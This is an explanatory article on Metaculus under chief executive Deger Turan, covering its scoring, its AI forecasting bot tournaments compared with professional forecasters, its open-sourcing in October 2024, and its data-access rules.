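# Metaculus under Deger Turan: the 2024 change of chief executive and the turn to AI forecasting

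## Who led Metaculus before and after April 2024, and what did the new chief executive promise?

Metaculus is an online platform where people, and more recently computer programs, estimate the probability of future events and are scored once the outcome is clear. The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright founded it in 2015. Its questions range from elections and epidemics to the date when artificial intelligence will match human abilities. Gaia Dempsey, a technology entrepreneur, ran the company in the early 2020s. In April 2024 Deger Turan, the head of a non-profit AI research laboratory, succeeded her as chief executive. Within three months Metaculus had announced tournaments for forecasting bots (programs that use a language model to submit forecasts without human help) and a plan to open-source its code.

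### How Metaculus works

Users can propose questions, which Metaculus edits heavily before they open. The final text must specify what will count as a yes or a no, or where the correct number or date will come from. Forecasters then enter a probability or, for a number or date, draw a curve showing how likely they think the different values are. They can revise their forecasts as news comes in. At the end, Metaculus resolves the question by declaring the outcome under the published criteria, and scores everyone who took part.

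Those criteria can become outdated. In *Scaling Superforecasting*, a summer 2024 interview with Turan on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz brought up a well-known Metaculus question from 2020 on when "weak" artificial general intelligence would arrive. A single system had to meet four conditions, including a strict Turing test in which expert interrogators fail to tell the machine from a person. Labenz thought AI had already passed the test in any sense that mattered, and that developers had no reason to build a system that hid how much it knew. Turan also had reservations about the wording. He would now prefer about 30 narrower questions, read together like a stock index.

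Metaculus combines each person's latest forecast into a Community Prediction, giving more weight to recent ones. In 2023 Metaculus called the result a time-weighted median, but a year later Turan described a weighted mean for yes-or-no questions. The choice matters when someone holds an extreme view. With three equally recent forecasts of 60, 70 and 95 per cent, the median is 70 and the mean is 75.

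Turan described the basic score as a comparison with a coin flip. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, minus the logarithm of one half. Someone who said 80 per cent gains about 0.47 if the event occurs and loses about 0.92 if it does not (in natural logarithms, before any rescaling). At 99 per cent the possible gain rises only to 0.68, while the possible loss grows to 3.9. The score therefore penalises overconfidence heavily, and a forecaster who thinks the chance is 60 per cent does best on average by entering 60. A second measure, the peer score, compares each forecaster's result with everyone else's.

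Turan distinguishes Metaculus from prediction markets because its users don't place bets. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs. A trader who agrees with a price of 60 per cent has no reason to trade, so the price doesn't reflect that agreement. On Metaculus, the same person can still record a forecast and earn a score. Turan said this difference made Metaculus more accurate than many rivals, and cited the blog Astral Codex Ten's comparison of forecasters in 2023 as outside evidence. He conceded that anyone who copies the Community Prediction will do pretty well in a tournament while contributing nothing new, which somewhat weakens the argument.

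Forecasters can also earn money on Metaculus. Metaculus (2026) offers $5,000 in prizes for the autumn season of the Metaculus Cup, a contest with new questions every week. It also hires forecasters with strong records as Pro Forecasters, or Pros. They work on private questions for clients such as federal agencies, hedge funds, retailers and think tanks, and explain their reasoning in writing. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation, described the entry requirements in an interview with one Pro, *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*. Pros must have scores in the top 2 per cent of all users, at least a year of forecasting experience, and a habit of explaining their methods. Metaculus had about two dozen Pros at the time.

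### Dempsey and the AI team of 2022

Before joining Metaculus, Dempsey co-founded DAQRI, an augmented reality company. According to the podcast Global Guessing, Metaculus's founders recruited her in 2019. When Metaculus announced her promotion to chief executive, the board president wrote that she had spent more than a year on the team, first as an adviser and then as the driving force behind its pandemic project. Together, the two accounts mean she became chief executive in 2020 at the earliest, but the exact date is unclear.

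By September 2022 Metaculus had collected a million predictions on more than 6,000 questions. In a post that month, Dempsey restated the mission she had set in May, which was to build "epistemic infrastructure", or shared tools that people around the world could use to understand and predict the hardest global problems. She named biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change and AI as the main areas of focus. Metaculus had also become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to stated public purposes.

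The rest of the post concerned AI. Metaculus was building a team "dedicated to AI forecasting" under Lawrence Phillips, until then its senior machine learning engineer. Phillips was hiring two analysts and an engineer, and would soon publish a detailed roadmap. Metaculus had worked on the subject before. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on AI progress from it, which Prieto (2023) analysed in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. The new team was to work on a larger scale. Metaculus advertised for people to keep its AI data in order, use models to produce forecasts on "an enormous set of questions" about the course of AI, and take the findings to researchers and decision makers.

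It is unclear how much of this the team delivered, or whether the roadmap ever appeared. On 30 May 2023 Metaculus (2023) published a review of its record on AI questions. In it, Mühlbacher and Scoblic reported that the Community Prediction clearly beat naive baselines, the scores that simple default guesses would earn. So did the Metaculus Prediction, a second aggregate that gave more weight to people with good records. A critic had called the site's performance on yes-or-no AI questions close to chance; Mühlbacher and Scoblic replied that this was true of only a small subset of the forecasts. However, Metaculus was assessing its own work. Nor do the pair's job titles (research scientist and director of nuclear risk) show that they belonged to Phillips's team. Metaculus also ran a tournament on Chinese AI chips in support of a policy institute, which its staff member Christian Williams included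 in a list of announcements, but nothing firmly connects the tournament to the team either.

Phillips left to found a company, FutureSearch, with Dan Schwarz, who was chief technology officer of Metaculus from October 2022 to August 2023, according to a biography at the Lifeboat Foundation. According to a FutureSearch press release, Phillips had "led Metaculus' AI team". The company's staff page lists six former Metaculus employees, including Schwarz, Mühlbacher and Tom Liptay, a former director of forecasting. FutureSearch builds AI systems that forecast, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, counts it among the start-ups whose systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. Metaculus would make AI forecasting its own next priority, but it is unclear whether anyone succeeded Phillips as head of its AI team.

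### The handover

Dempsey announced on 18 April 2024 that Turan would take over. Her reasons for leaving are not clear from the public record. Turan talked at length that summer about why he had joined, but mentioned Dempsey only as someone he had discussed his ideas with beforehand. She may have kept a role, since me.sh's *Gaia Dempsey* lists her as a board member and special adviser, but that profile is undated and automatically compiled, and no more reliable source confirms it.

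Turan had spent much of the previous eight years on a related problem, how institutions can take in what very large numbers of people tell them. As a student at Stanford, he worked with the linguist Dan Jurafsky on about two million public comments to the US communications regulator about net neutrality. Many were copies of a form letter, and he found it difficult to decide how much these should count compared with comments that people had written themselves or that bots had generated. Although the tools of the time were mostly simple methods for grouping similar texts, officials learned new things from them.

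Turan then founded Cerebra Technologies, which tracked shifts in public opinion and consumer demand. According to FAS's speaker biography, *Vehbi Deger Turan*, the company covered 300 million people and had governments, hedge funds and retailers as customers. Other biographies use almost the same wording, so the figure probably comes from Turan himself.

His next post is better documented by outside sources. The privacy expert Peter Eckersley had founded the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI could serve human well-being, and died unexpectedly in September 2022. The magazine Wired reported that Turan signed on to lead it, as did *AI Objectives Institute looks to course correct AI development* (2023), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. His longest project there was Talk to the City, software that uses a language model to sort free-text answers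 by topic and point of view. Turan's favourite case was a labour union concerned with veterans' health, which had only 20 days to settle a policy. It put an open question to its members, received about 200 replies in the first round, and within a day could send four distinct viewpoints back to them for comment.

Recent profiles disagree on whether Turan still heads the institute. A mentor page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, MATS's *Vehbi Deger Turan (Metaculus)*, has "President @ AIO" in its heading, but the biography underneath puts the presidency before Metaculus. Foresight Institute's *Deger Turan* and the FAS biography both use the past tense. Most likely he has stepped down and the heading is out of date. He may have held both jobs for a time, since the 2024 notes to another podcast episode, Consistently Candid's *#12 Deger Turan on all things forecasting*, gave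 him both titles. He has kept some tie to the institute, since the MATS page offers fellows the institute's resources as well as those of Metaculus. MATS, the Foresight Institute and Lawfare's *Deger Turan* all name him as chief executive of Metaculus.

### Turan's reasons

Turan told The Cognitive Revolution that he turned to forecasting because Talk to the City could show what a community wanted but not whether a given policy would achieve it. He pictured a division of labour in which the people affected say what they want, policymakers set out the available actions, and experts estimate where each action would lead. He distrusted the search for agreement on its own. In one civic data set, nearly everyone wanted more bicycle lanes, but people disagreed once a specific street was named.

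Turan thought the accuracy of crowd forecasts was well enough proven. He was puzzled that so few institutions used them, and he blamed earlier research for pursuing accuracy and neglecting usefulness. He gave an example from a visit to Taiwan. A Metaculus forecast about a Chinese challenge to the island's electricity grid had jumped from 30 to 40 per cent, with no comments to explain the change. A contact who worked on the issue for the government told him the number was no use without a reason. Turan also had examples of forecasts that had helped people. One Metaculus user credited the site's forecasts for a move from Kyiv to Lviv on 13 February 2022, shortly before the Russian invasion. He admitted that evidence of usefulness is almost always anecdotal.

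Turan called the larger aim "epistemic security". He did not formally define the term, but used it to describe a public that can form well-founded views of the future and inspect the reasoning behind them. He likened Metaculus to a "Wikipedia about the future". The aim could fail, he said, if bots reached conclusions among themselves that people treated as authoritative but could not follow. He thought inexpensive explanations written by language models could prevent this, provided that the explanations were correct and did not merely look correct.

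### Two meanings of "AI forecasting"

In 2022 Dempsey used "AI forecasting" to mean people predicting how AI would develop. The AI Forecasting Benchmark of 2024 is a contest in which AI systems make the predictions, on subjects from French politics to film revenues. Despite the shared name, the work differs. Forecasting about AI needs good questions and people who know the field, while forecasting by AI needs software, a stream of questions and a human standard to measure against. Turan linked the two because forecasting is itself an AI capability, and he hoped the tournaments would give early warning of what AI systems could do. The tournaments have since shown a steep rise in the bots' forecasting skill, and Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reports that professional forecasters keep only a narrow lead.

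Forecasting about AI continued in 2024, and Turan spoke enthusiastically of a question series on the five years after general AI arrives. But the new public commitments mostly concerned bots, software and the usefulness of forecasts.

### The promises of 2024

- 5 June: Turan (2024) announced that Metaculus would go open source in the third quarter of the year, and that outsiders' code, bug reports and forecasts would decide much of what it built. He said that Metaculus made its tools "for the public benefit", and promised forecasters better infrastructure and readers more accurate combined forecasts.
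- 8 July: the AI Forecasting Benchmark opened. Williams had announced $120,000 in prizes for the series, with $30,000 for the first quarter. Turan described a year of quarterly rounds that would compare bots with the Pros and with the Community Prediction, and would go beyond yes-or-no questions from the fourth quarter.
- About the end of July: Turan told The Cognitive Revolution that Metaculus would launch "mini-Metaculuses", separate sites or sections that each serve one goal, such as reducing homelessness in San Francisco. He hoped that many would appear within the next quarter.
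- In the same interview, without a deadline: indexes that combine dozens of related forecasts, fuller explanations of the reasoning behind forecasts, and a larger role for outside experts in writing questions.
- With no fixed date: Chevalier, in *Predictions as Public Works Project*, writing for Metaculus with input from Turan, committed it to forecasts that lead to smarter decisions, and named trustworthiness and ease of interpretation among the preconditions.

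## How do the bot tournaments work, and what have they shown?

In the first year of the AI Forecasting Benchmark, each quarterly contest had $30,000 in prizes and 250 to 500 yes-or-no questions, each open for 24 hours. Bots had to give a written rationale with every probability. Metaculus hid the Community Prediction so that bots could not copy it, and a team of Pros answered some of the same questions without the bots having access to their forecasts.

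### Why the questions concern the future

A language model learns from a large amount of text, so a question about a past event may only test whether that text contained the answer. Many researchers still test their bots on closed questions because this "backtesting" takes hours instead of months. They pick events that happened after the model's training text ends and limit its searches to articles published before those events. In a May 2026 review of the research, Metaculus explained that answers can still leak through because search engines sometimes misdate articles and developers can be wrong about when a model's training text ends.

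The review gives the example of a system by Phan and colleagues that seemed to beat the human crowd on 177 past Metaculus questions. Its Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities, so lower is better) was 0.0934, against 0.0952 for the crowd. However, the system's forecasts received a final statistical correction that the crowd's did not. Without that correction, the system scored 0.0999. An informal test on other questions also did not reproduce the result.

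The bots forecast events that have not happened yet, so the outcomes cannot leak, but the results are slow to arrive. The spring 2026 tournament ended on 15 April, and Wilson published the analysis on 2 September.

### How the contest has changed

Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions to the tournaments in the first quarter of 2025, one quarter later than Turan had said it would. Four-month seasons later replaced the quarterly rounds, and in February 2026 Turan introduced the name FutureEval. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, each season now has $50,000 in prizes. With MiniBench, a $1,000 contest that runs every two weeks, the total comes to about $175,000 a year. FutureEval also includes a leaderboard of the major AI models, all given the same prompt.

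Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the current procedure in most detail. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Each question was open to the bots for 90 minutes. Ten Pros answered 99 of these questions, which Metaculus chose at random, with some adjustments for scheduling. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots' 90 minutes fell at the end of those three days, so both groups' final forecasts could draw on roughly the same news.

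Metaculus then forms a team of the ten bots that rank highest on the questions the Pros did not answer, and combines their forecasts on the questions that both bots and Pros answered. For a yes-or-no question, the team's forecast is the median of their forecasts. Selecting the team on separate questions matters because, with so many entrants, some will do well on any given set by luck.

### The head-to-head score

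For each shared question, the bot team's score is:

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

The score uses the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose the bots say there is an 80 per cent chance of an event and the Pros say 90. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9), or about −11.8. If it does not, the score uses 20 and 10 per cent instead, and the bots get about +69.3, enough to offset their losses on almost six events that happen. Over many such questions, the bots would have a positive total score if more than about 15 per cent of the events did not happen.

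Metaculus averages these scores over the season. On yes-or-no questions, an average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower, in relative terms, than the Pros did. An average of −1 means it was about 1 per cent lower.

### The results so far

| Season | Bots in team | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 9 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
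| Q4 2024 | 1 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | 10 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Q2 2025 | 10 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 (one-sided) |
| Spring 2026 | 10 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.247 (one-sided) |
| Summer 2026 | 10 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 (estimate) | 0.935 |

The latest result is in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The interval for that season is estimated from the p-value and assumes that the teams again shared about 100 questions.

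A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two teams were equally accurate. Metaculus has sometimes used a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the Pros' favour and so halves the p-value when the Pros are ahead. The two-sided equivalent for spring 2026 is about 0.49, which can be compared with the summer's 0.935.

The autumn 2025 season is missing from the table because it has no Pro comparison. Metaculus held the bot contest, with 134 entrants, and afterwards published a survey of bot makers and a collection of their advice. It is unclear why the Pros did not take part. Metaculus's May 2026 review counts only the four Pro comparisons from Q3 2024 to Q2 2025. Without an autumn comparison, nobody can tell from these tournaments when between mid-2025 and early 2026 the bots caught up.

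### How much the scores can bear

In February 2025 Metaculus published its Q4 2024 results under the headline "Bots Are Closing The Gap". The score had improved by 2.4 points, but each season's average had a margin of error of about 10 points, so the change could easily have been chance. The bots did worse in the next two seasons, which Metaculus lists under the headlines "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots" and "Pros Maintain Clear Lead".

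The bot team had also shrunk, from nine bots in the first season to one in the second. In spring 2026 the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. That gap is as large as the whole gain reported for Q4 2024, so the first two seasons are hard to compare. Metaculus has used a simpler selection rule, with ten bots, since Q1 2025.

Metaculus has since backed away from its early interpretation. In its report on the Q2 2025 season, it found "no clear trend emerging". A year later, Metaculus added that the bots' true level might have been −15 in each of the first four seasons. This is consistent with the figures, since −15 lies inside all four intervals.

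The jump from −20.03 to −1.25, however, is about four times its standard error, far more than luck with the questions would normally produce. The spring interval was also less than half as wide as the Q2 2025 interval, on a similar number of questions (99 in spring, 93 in Q2 2025). That suggests the two teams' forecasts had moved closer together as well as becoming similar in average accuracy.

It is much harder to tell whether the Pros are still ahead. Metaculus warned that the spring result "should not be confused with a tie", because the sample was too small to show that the true gap was zero. With that season's spread of scores, it would take more than 800 shared questions to narrow the margin of error to 1.25 points. Wilson is also cautious about the change between spring and summer, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.784).

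In spring the Pros scored better on 64 per cent of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The worked example shows how this could happen if the bots were more cautious, though the result does not prove that they were. The bots trailed on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice ones (−5.02) but led on numeric ones (+3.47). In Q2 2025 they had been far behind on all three. Metaculus advised readers not to give these breakdowns much weight, and the multiple-choice figure is based on only nine questions.

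Individual Pros still do better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. By summer only four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. These rankings may overstate the Pros' lead, because Pros can learn from each other's forecasts while each bot works alone. Other features of the contest favour the bots. The software rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the expected range. This spares weak bots their worst scores, although people cannot enter such forecasts either. Some developers also found they could raise their scores on questions with whole-number answers by putting all the probability on whole numbers, which is impractical for a person drawing a curve by hand. Metaculus converts such questions to another format when it finds them.

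### What makes a good bot

For the first year, the choice of language model mattered most. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which generally run a news search, give a model the same short prompt five times and combine the answers. One based on OpenAI's o1 won the Q1 2025 contest, and one based on o3 came second out of 96 in the following quarter. The best simple bot then fell to 14th of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

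Plain bots lost ground to bots with better "scaffolding", the software around a model that can plan searches, consult several models and check the results. In autumn 2025 the top five bots with scaffolding beat the plain version by 5 to 11 points per question on the peer score. Plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimated that good scaffolding was worth around nine months of progress in the models themselves. Nearly everyone had a strong model by then, and Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* of 39 developers concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once all bots use frontier models.

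Extra reasoning also helps. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard and a higher-reasoning version, and the higher-reasoning version won all eight comparisons. If the versions were equally good and the comparisons were independent, that would happen about once in 256 tries. The true odds are less extreme because all the pairs answered the same questions.

The evidence on search is weaker. No single search provider has been clearly better than the rest, but in the autumn survey prize winners used an average of 1.75 research sources, compared with one for the others. Developers who pay for several sources may well put more effort into other parts of their bots too, so the extra sources may not explain the winners' success. Metaculus tested 33 bot features in the spring survey, and none had a significant link to performance after it corrected for the number of tests.

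In spring, combined teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and larger ones did worse. The drop was starker in summer, when the top ten bots were almost level with the Pros but a team of all 274 scored −12.08, slightly worse than the nine-bot team of 2024. Only a small group at the top is therefore close to the Pros. Bot makers don't need a lot of money or staff to do well, however, since hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots in spring. FutureSearch, the company of Metaculus's former AI team leader, finished 41st that season because its bot answered only 51 questions. Its average score would have put it in the top five, though over so few questions this may have been luck.

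### Evidence from outside the tournaments

The main independent comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It measures AI systems against superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Half of its questions come automatically from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, including Metaculus. In July 2026 ForecastBench reported that AI models had probably reached parity with the superforecasters. Metaculus found a similar result in spring and summer, with different questions and people.

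Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a stake in the answer, disputes the finding in *Not So Fast*. It objects that many of the questions resolve from public databases, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, but clients ask about new geopolitical situations for which there is little data. It also suspects that some systems largely copy the market price. *The Copier Line*, a critical analysis of the benchmark's market questions, supports this suspicion. Forecasters on those questions see the current price, and of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the price they saw and none demonstrably beat it.

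The copying problem is smaller in Metaculus's tournaments, because the bots see neither the Community Prediction nor the Pros' forecasts. A bot with web search might still find betting odds on the same event. Good Judgment's complaint about the type of question applies more strongly to Metaculus. The spring questions all concerned events due by May 2026, such as the price of petrol in April and the ranking of global temperatures in March. Success on those questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting several years ahead.

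Bots can also compete against people in the Metaculus Cup, but they cannot win prizes. Metaculus runs the Cup, so the evidence is only partly independent. One of its own simple bots, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, placed 37th of 551 in summer 2025 and 23rd of 539 in the autumn. Another, based on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, placed 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. Many entrants answer few questions, which makes these rankings look better than they are. Among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the spring questions, the Claude bot was also 33rd.

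Specialised bots have done much better. People took the top two places in the spring 2026 Cup, and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) calls this a statistical dead heat, because a Cup has only about fifty questions and luck matters a lot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives the standings of the summer Cup on 20 August, with a bot called laertes first and bots in five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best forecasters.

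The Economist followed in September with an article whose web address contains the claim that AI now beats "some of the best human forecasters". Alexander cites it for the stronger claim that AI equals or beats top human performance. The Cup results fit the weaker claim better. A few bots near the top of a short contest show that the best are competitive, but when many bots enter, one may lead by chance. The three tests are also not fully separate, because some of the same names appear in more than one. Laertes and manticAI, which was fifth in the August standings, were both on the spring team that faced the Pros. A bot called cassi came sixth in the spring bot tournament and was fourth in the Cup in August, and a system of that name is among the leaders on ForecastBench.

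### Which launch aims were met

Metaculus held the four quarterly rounds it had announced, compared bots with Pros in each, and then continued the series. It also made the planned comparison with the Community Prediction, which appears as a baseline on the model leaderboard. In May 2026, Metaculus described bots as close to the Community Prediction in accuracy.

The tournaments have done less well at giving the early warning Turan hoped for. The same May review put the Pros ahead "by a large margin" and projected from the trend that simple bots would match them around June 2027. The spring tournament had already closed when the review appeared, with the best bots nearly level with the Pros. In July Alexander took the trend line, added nine months for scaffolding, and expected parity in about six months. The spring results, published in September, showed that even his forecast was cautious.

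Metaculus had also promised to measure the bots' calibration and logical consistency. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them happen. Metaculus published a calibration analysis that applied a statistical correction to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025. The correction improved the Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice ones, so the bots' probabilities were slightly off. Logical consistency means that related forecasts fit together. For example, a bot should not rate an event as more likely by June than by December of the same year. It is unclear whether Metaculus ever published a measure of the bots' consistency.

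## Did Metaculus become open source as promised?

Metaculus published its website's code on 7 October 2024, a week after the end of the quarter in which Turan had promised to make it open source. Anyone may read, change and reuse open-source code under its published licence. There is much less evidence that Turan kept several smaller promises about how Metaculus would plan its work and support other projects.

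### The June 2024 plan

Before he joined, Turan wondered why Metaculus was not already open source. He found that people there were discussing the idea but had three worries: attackers might find security holes in the published code, outsiders might find the code too hard to work with, and some forecasters might discover tricks for raising their scores, which would be unfair to the rest.

In his post of 5 June, Turan argued that the benefits of opening the code now outweighed the risks, because a new scoring system had run for some time without problems. This mainly addresses the worry that people would game the scores, and only partly, because the code was still private during that time. The logarithmic score rewards honest forecasts even from people who know the formula, so the risk is mistakes in the surrounding software.

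Turan admitted that the code was "far from perfect" and thought Metaculus could improve it better with outside help. He made no separate argument about security, but Metaculus planned an internal audit, and since 10 September 2024 it has offered $200 to $2,000 to the first person who reports a given vulnerability. The top reward is for flaws that are easy to exploit and affect most users.

Besides the release date, Turan made four commitments:

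- Metaculus would make its roadmap and building process public.
- It would give people a better view of its decision-making criteria and discussions.
- It would explain how others could modify, use and distribute the code, set coding standards, and describe how it would handle submissions.
- It would help add its best features to other open-source forecasting projects.

He invited researchers to use Metaculus's data to test their own methods of combining forecasts, and non-profits to build internal forecasting systems on its software. He also reserved the right to sell proprietary products to businesses. He saw earning revenue as part of getting people to use forecasts.

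### The rewrite

Turan's June post did not mention replacing the code before publishing it, but Metaculus rewrote the whole site first. Chevalier said that the site dated from 2016 and its code was old. Metaculus wanted a fresh start so that it could try new tools quickly and outsiders could build on the code. The rewrite may already have been under way in June, as four months is a short time to rebuild a site of this size. Either way, outsiders first saw the new code when it was nearly finished, although Turan had argued for improving the old code in public with their help.

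Chevalier's *A Massive Rewrite, A Slate of Improvements, and Going Open Source* (2024) and Williams's shorter *Metaculus Is Open Source* (2024) announced the release on 7 October. Williams listed better user profiles, more control over notifications, and a way to zoom in on part of a forecast's history. By February 2025 Metaculus had added automatic translation into Spanish, Portuguese, Czech and Chinese, and forecasters could withdraw forecasts they no longer wanted to update. By Metaculus's own assessment (2025), the rewrite greatly sped up its work on new features.

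Chevalier acknowledged that Metaculus had cut or simplified "some less-used features" but did not name them. The site's current FAQ mentions two removed features but does not attribute either removal to the rewrite. Users can no longer create private questions, although they can still find their old ones. In November 2024, a month after the release, Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction, its second aggregate forecast. On questions resolved in 2021, it was about as accurate as the simpler Community Prediction, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108.

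The rewrite caused extra work for bot makers, whose next tournament opened on 8 October. Their bots read questions and submit forecasts through Metaculus's software interface, or API. Williams warned in *Updates to Metaculus API* that Metaculus had renamed or moved much of the information about each question and removed some of it. Developers had to change the code that read questions, but the code that submitted forecasts would still work. Metaculus let them test the new format before the switch.

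There is little public evidence of what ordinary users thought. Williams also posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it drew one comment, from someone who loved the new profiles, the formatting options for comments and the filter for private notes. Chevalier's post on the same forum drew a complaint that its title and opening were grandiose. The opening line was soon removed and someone thanked the critic in a reply, but the exchange was not about the new site.

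### What outsiders have done with the code

Metaculus's code is on GitHub, a site where developers share and work on software. Its page there lists a licence, but the README, the introductory document for developers, does not explain what the licence allows. The README does have step-by-step instructions for running the site on one's own computer, a sample database, and a link to a list of tasks suitable for newcomers. Metaculus encourages contributors to include tests with their changes and sends a hoodie to anyone who makes a meaningful contribution. The README lacks a full set of coding standards, and Metaculus still calls it a work in progress.

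Development has continued. An unofficial copy of Metaculus's GitHub page from March 2026 lists 5,589 commits, or recorded changes to the code. A copy from July lists 5,913, which is 324 more. Between January and July, Metaculus also updated the setup instructions and corrected the download address for the sample database. The commit totals do not show whether staff or volunteers made the changes.

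The only figures on outside involvement come from Metaculus's February 2025 update. A third of code contributors were from outside the company, and a dozen organisations had "forked" the code, or made their own copies on GitHub. Both figures are hard to interpret. Metaculus did not give the total number of contributors, and someone who corrected one line counts as much as someone who built a major feature. A fork takes a few clicks and is often just the first step in proposing a change. By July 2026, 109 GitHub users had starred the project, which is similar to bookmarking it. That is modest for a well-known website, though stars measure interest rather than use.

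It is unclear whether any organisation runs its own copy. When Turan announced the plan, one commenter on the forum knew of several organisations that wanted an internal forecasting system but could not find good open-source software for it. Metaculus said in February 2025 that it was receiving enquiries about running separate copies, but did not name anyone who had done so. Organisations that would rather not run their own copy can pay Metaculus for a private section of its site.

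Ozzie Gooen, whose organisation QURI makes open-source forecasting tools, had doubted that many people would run copies. He welcomed Turan's decision but expected the code to be a "monolith", one large program that others would find difficult to install or reuse. QURI had published the code of its own web applications, and Gooen did not know of anyone who had copied and run them. The setup instructions for Metaculus support his view. A developer needs a main database, a second store for temporary data, a program for background tasks, and separate software for the pages users see. A professional web developer could manage this, but it is a lot of work for a small non-profit.

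Open code can still be useful to people who never run the whole site. Another commenter told Gooen that QURI's code had helped with fixing bugs and building a smaller tool. Similarly, Glama's *Metaculus MCP Server*, a July 2026 page in a directory of tools for AI agents, describes software that lets the agents read Metaculus questions and submit forecasts. The software's developer adapted Metaculus's published method for turning a few percentiles into a full probability curve. Gooen had recommended separating out parts such as the charts of probability distributions so that other sites could use them, but it is unclear whether Metaculus has done this.

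The closest thing to a public roadmap is Chevalier's post from around the time of the release. It lists many ideas, such as writing questions with decision makers and linking conditional forecasts into trees, but gives no dates or order of priority. The README does not mention a roadmap. Metaculus invites anyone to propose changes on GitHub and offers to discuss them there, so outsiders can follow some of its decisions. It is unclear whether Metaculus has published its criteria for choosing between proposals.

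There is also no clear example of Metaculus adding its features to another project's code. It publishes templates for forecasting bots, but those are mainly for its own tournaments.

### What Metaculus still controls

Anyone who can read code can now check how the site is meant to calculate scores and combine forecasts. The code could settle whether the Community Prediction is a weighted median or, as Turan described it, a weighted mean. The FAQ still describes a median, and in its example, forecasts of 80, 60 and 20 per cent give a Community Prediction of 60, whereas a simple mean would be about 53.

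The published code alone is not enough for outsiders to audit the site, however. They cannot be sure that the live site runs exactly that version. To recalculate a Community Prediction, they would also need the individual forecasts behind it, and Metaculus controls access to those.

Automated access to the aggregate forecasts is also limited. When Metaculus (2023) launched its API in February 2023, it advertised aggregate forecasts on more than 7,000 questions. By July 2026, according to the developer's summary on Glama of the official rules, an ordinary account could retrieve the Community Prediction through the API on only about 50. Bot developers can apply for a free tier that covers about 250 open and 250 resolved questions, or about 7 per cent of the number advertised in 2023. Forecasters can still see the Community Prediction on the website.

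Every API request now needs a token linked to a user account, and Metaculus's server rejected a request the developer sent without one. Under Metaculus's March 2026 API guide, anyone with a token could download the data for a single question, but only administrators and approved users could download whole projects, such as tournaments. The July summary describes single-question downloads as restricted too, so Metaculus may have tightened the rules in between.

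Metaculus also restricts how people use its data. Users need written permission before using API data to train or evaluate AI models, and a separate agreement for any commercial use. Metaculus has plausible reasons for this, since AI companies might pay for the data and bots could copy the Community Prediction. But the restrictions fit poorly with Turan's invitation to researchers in June 2024, because a researcher who wants to test a new way of combining forecasts needs a large set of past forecasts and now has to ask Metaculus for them.

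Metaculus' *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* (2025) are stricter still. They forbid entrants to collect data from the site automatically or to store any significant part of its content. Entrants keep ownership of what they submit but give Metaculus a permanent licence to use it. The rules also forbid any attempt to obtain the site's source code, which Metaculus had published 14 months earlier. That ban is probably standard legal wording that nobody updated.

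Metaculus also keeps most of the control over questions. Moderators it appoints choose which proposed questions to publish, and only its administrators can declare the outcomes. The exception is a set of experimental spaces run by volunteers, which Metaculus presented as another way to decentralise forecasting as it moved to open source. The volunteers can publish questions within minutes and declare the outcomes themselves, but scores there do not count towards a forecaster's record on the main site.

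An organisation that copied the code would get working software, but the sample database contains only a small part of the real site's data and few open questions. The organisation would have to write its own questions, determine their outcomes and, hardest of all, find enough good forecasters to make the combined forecasts worth reading.

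## What public benefit did Metaculus promise, and what did it deliver?

Metaculus became a public benefit corporation in September 2022, 19 months before Turan took over. Its charter commits it to three purposes:

- helping forecasters and forecasting researchers to learn and grow as a community
- informing the decisions of organisations that serve the public good
- giving the public more access to forecasts on matters of public interest

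Metaculus promised to report on these commitments every year. It was already describing its work as a public service. Dempsey announced a grant that July under the title *Metaculus Awarded $5.5M Grant to Advance Forecasting as a Public Good*.

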